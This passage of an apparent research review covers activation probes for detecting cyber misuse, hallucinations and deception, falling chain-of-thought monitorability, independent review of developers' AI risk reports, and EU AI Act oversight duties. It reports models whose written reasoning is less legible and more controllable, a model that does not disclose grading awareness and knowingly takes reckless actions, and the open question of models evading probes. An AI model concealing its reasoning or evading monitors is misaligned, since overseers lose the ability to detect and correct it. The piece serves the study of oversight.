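The system with the probe costs about an eighth as much as the best text-only one. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the difference could easily be chance, since at the text-only system's rate we would expect fewer than two vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. It refused slightly more traffic. In a trial on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. Some of those flags were presumably correct, but without knowing how many, nobody can work out the number of flags per real case.

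Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Because all of them had learned from similar data, this is good evidence that activations add useful information for this task. The researchers used the test data to choose how to weight the two scores, but equal weights did almost as well.

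Google DeepMind's results for cyber misuse are similar on cost and less clear on accuracy. The error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. Probes were less reliable on some kinds of conversation missing from their training data, and every method missed some attacks. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

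The largest reported advantage over text monitors comes from the company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions with AI agents. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3, with both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On the test set, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. These figures can't be used in the formula above because the detection rate counts passages and the false-positive rate counts conversations.

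The comparison also favours the probe, because Kimi K3 had only a written policy to work from and no training for the task. On single requests outside the training data, the text monitors did better at low false-alarm rates. At one setting the probe caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. The probe slowed the model's output by 0.6% when it had an extra processor to itself, and by 4.8% with 64 users when it shared the model's four processors.

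### Hallucinations, and how much the activations add

Probes can also flag likely errors while a model is generating text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model that could search the web. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also fine-tuned small parts of the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes more compute.

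With a threshold that flags 10% of the correct details, the better probe catches about 72% of the invented ones. If 50 of 1,000 details are invented, that gives 36 correct alarms and 95 false ones, or fewer than four alarms per error caught. Readers face far fewer false alarms per real case than with cyberattacks, even though the probe is no more accurate, because invented details are much more common. Obeso and colleagues still consider the probes too unreliable for production. When they made a model decline to answer whenever the score was high, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

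Their probes also worked on text that another model had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects hallucinations from the activations of a separate "observer" model that reads the answer. Much of the signal must therefore be in the text, and the activations are a convenient way to extract it. This means outsiders can check a closed model's answers by running an open model over them and applying the probe to the open model's activations.

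Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors on cases where a user or a hidden instruction had pushed a model towards the answer it gave. The monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the push. One monitor read the activations from the original run. Three others read activations from the same model as it reread the exchange with different wording, a different layout or a notice that it was a replay. The first monitor did best in every setting, but its AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. Its advantage was larger when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour.

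Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared activations with all the signals they could get from the output, including token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations to these signals raised the AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, but by only about 0.004 when models had to recall the identifiers of security weaknesses, because the output alone already gave nearly perfect predictions there. These results suggest that the best reason to use a probe is usually that it takes less computation, though it can also modestly improve accuracy on some tasks.

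### Deception

Someone can check whether a request is harmful by reading it, and whether a citation exists by looking it up. Deception is harder to label, because it depends on what the model represents as true and why it wrote something else. Researchers can tell a model to lie and train a probe on the result, but the probe may detect the instruction or the role-play rather than the deception. If they train deception into a model instead, the probe may detect traces of that training.

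Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants to use probes that need little compute as a first line of defence against deception and scheming. It calls one early study a good proof of concept, but has found significant conceptual problems with naive approaches. A commenter in the forum discussion *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly considers probes highly reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, but thinks that evaluating them for hidden deception will take advances in mechanistic interpretability or behavioural testing.

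Nobody can calculate the number of alarms per real case of deception, because the base rate is unknown and, without reliable labels, the other two rates in the formula apply only to the artificial examples. Alfano and colleagues also leave open whether their probe would work on a model that deliberately tried to evade it.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Until recently, monitoring a model's written reasoning was a good alternative to probes for this kind of problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that it can be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. But it works less well on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease in monitorability is "substantial" and holds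 across most output lengths.

The news site Forkast reports that controllability, roughly how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. If a model can control its written reasoning, that reasoning is less dependable evidence of how it reached its answer, though the measurement doesn't show how often Astra hides anything. Forkast also attributes the less legible reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more of its computation before it writes anything.

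Anthropic describes a similar change but doesn't quantify it. Its system card for Mythos 5 says the model's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The card also says the model doesn't always say so when it thinks about how its work will be graded. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them.

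As written reasoning becomes less informative, probes that read activations become more useful relative to monitors that read the reasoning, but the probes don't become more accurate. When Oldfield and colleagues switched off written reasoning, the original activations still gave only a small advantage. Their models answered with a single token, so the advantage could be larger for an agent that plans over many steps without writing the plan down. Researchers would have to test that on tasks where they know what the model was planning.

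### Who sees the alarms

A monitor's warning improves oversight only if it reaches someone who can act on it and is accountable for the decision. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. But a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally sees the model's answers and perhaps a refusal, not the monitor's scores, so the pharmacist responsible for the advice may never learn that a monitor nearly blocked it.

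Orgad and colleagues point out that safety concerns centre on the most powerful models, but companies often keep these closed, so outside researchers cannot use most interpretability methods on them.

Independent reviewers sometimes get more information than other outsiders. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

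METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

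So evidence from inside the models, along with everything else Anthropic offered about their alignment, carried less weight than the limits on what the models could do. Those limits will stop being reassuring as models improve, and the case for safety will then depend on the evidence METR found inadequate. The redactions mattered again, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

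Developers could let outsiders check a monitor without releasing the model's weights. They could publish the share of traffic it flags, how many alarms people review and how many of those turn out to be real. An evaluator could also submit harmful and harmless test cases, without telling the developer which are which, and count the alarms.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Three of its articles concern transparency, oversight and explanation:

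| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and human oversight |
| 14 | Mainly the provider, through the system's design | People can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
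| 86 | The organisation using the system | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if someone asks whom the decision significantly and adversely affects |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk because of their listed use, so people will probably not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either.

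None of the three articles requires anyone to analyse weights or activations. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods", but only as an example of what can help people read an output correctly. For most decisions, tests on inputs and outputs should be enough. A bank that turns down a loan can rerun the application with a higher income or a shorter credit history and see which change reverses the result. This test gives the applicant something to act on, and is better evidence than a chatbot's fluent explanation of its own answer.

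Analyzing a model's internals could still help a provider meet Article 13, for example by revealing that the system relies on something nobody thought to vary in testing. The provider of a closed model can do this analysis but a bank that rents the model can't, so the bank depends on the instructions it receives. An explanation doesn't amount to oversight under Article 14, because people who see one can become worse at noticing a model's mistakes. A provider would have to test whether the bank's staff overrule the system more accurately with the explanation than without it.
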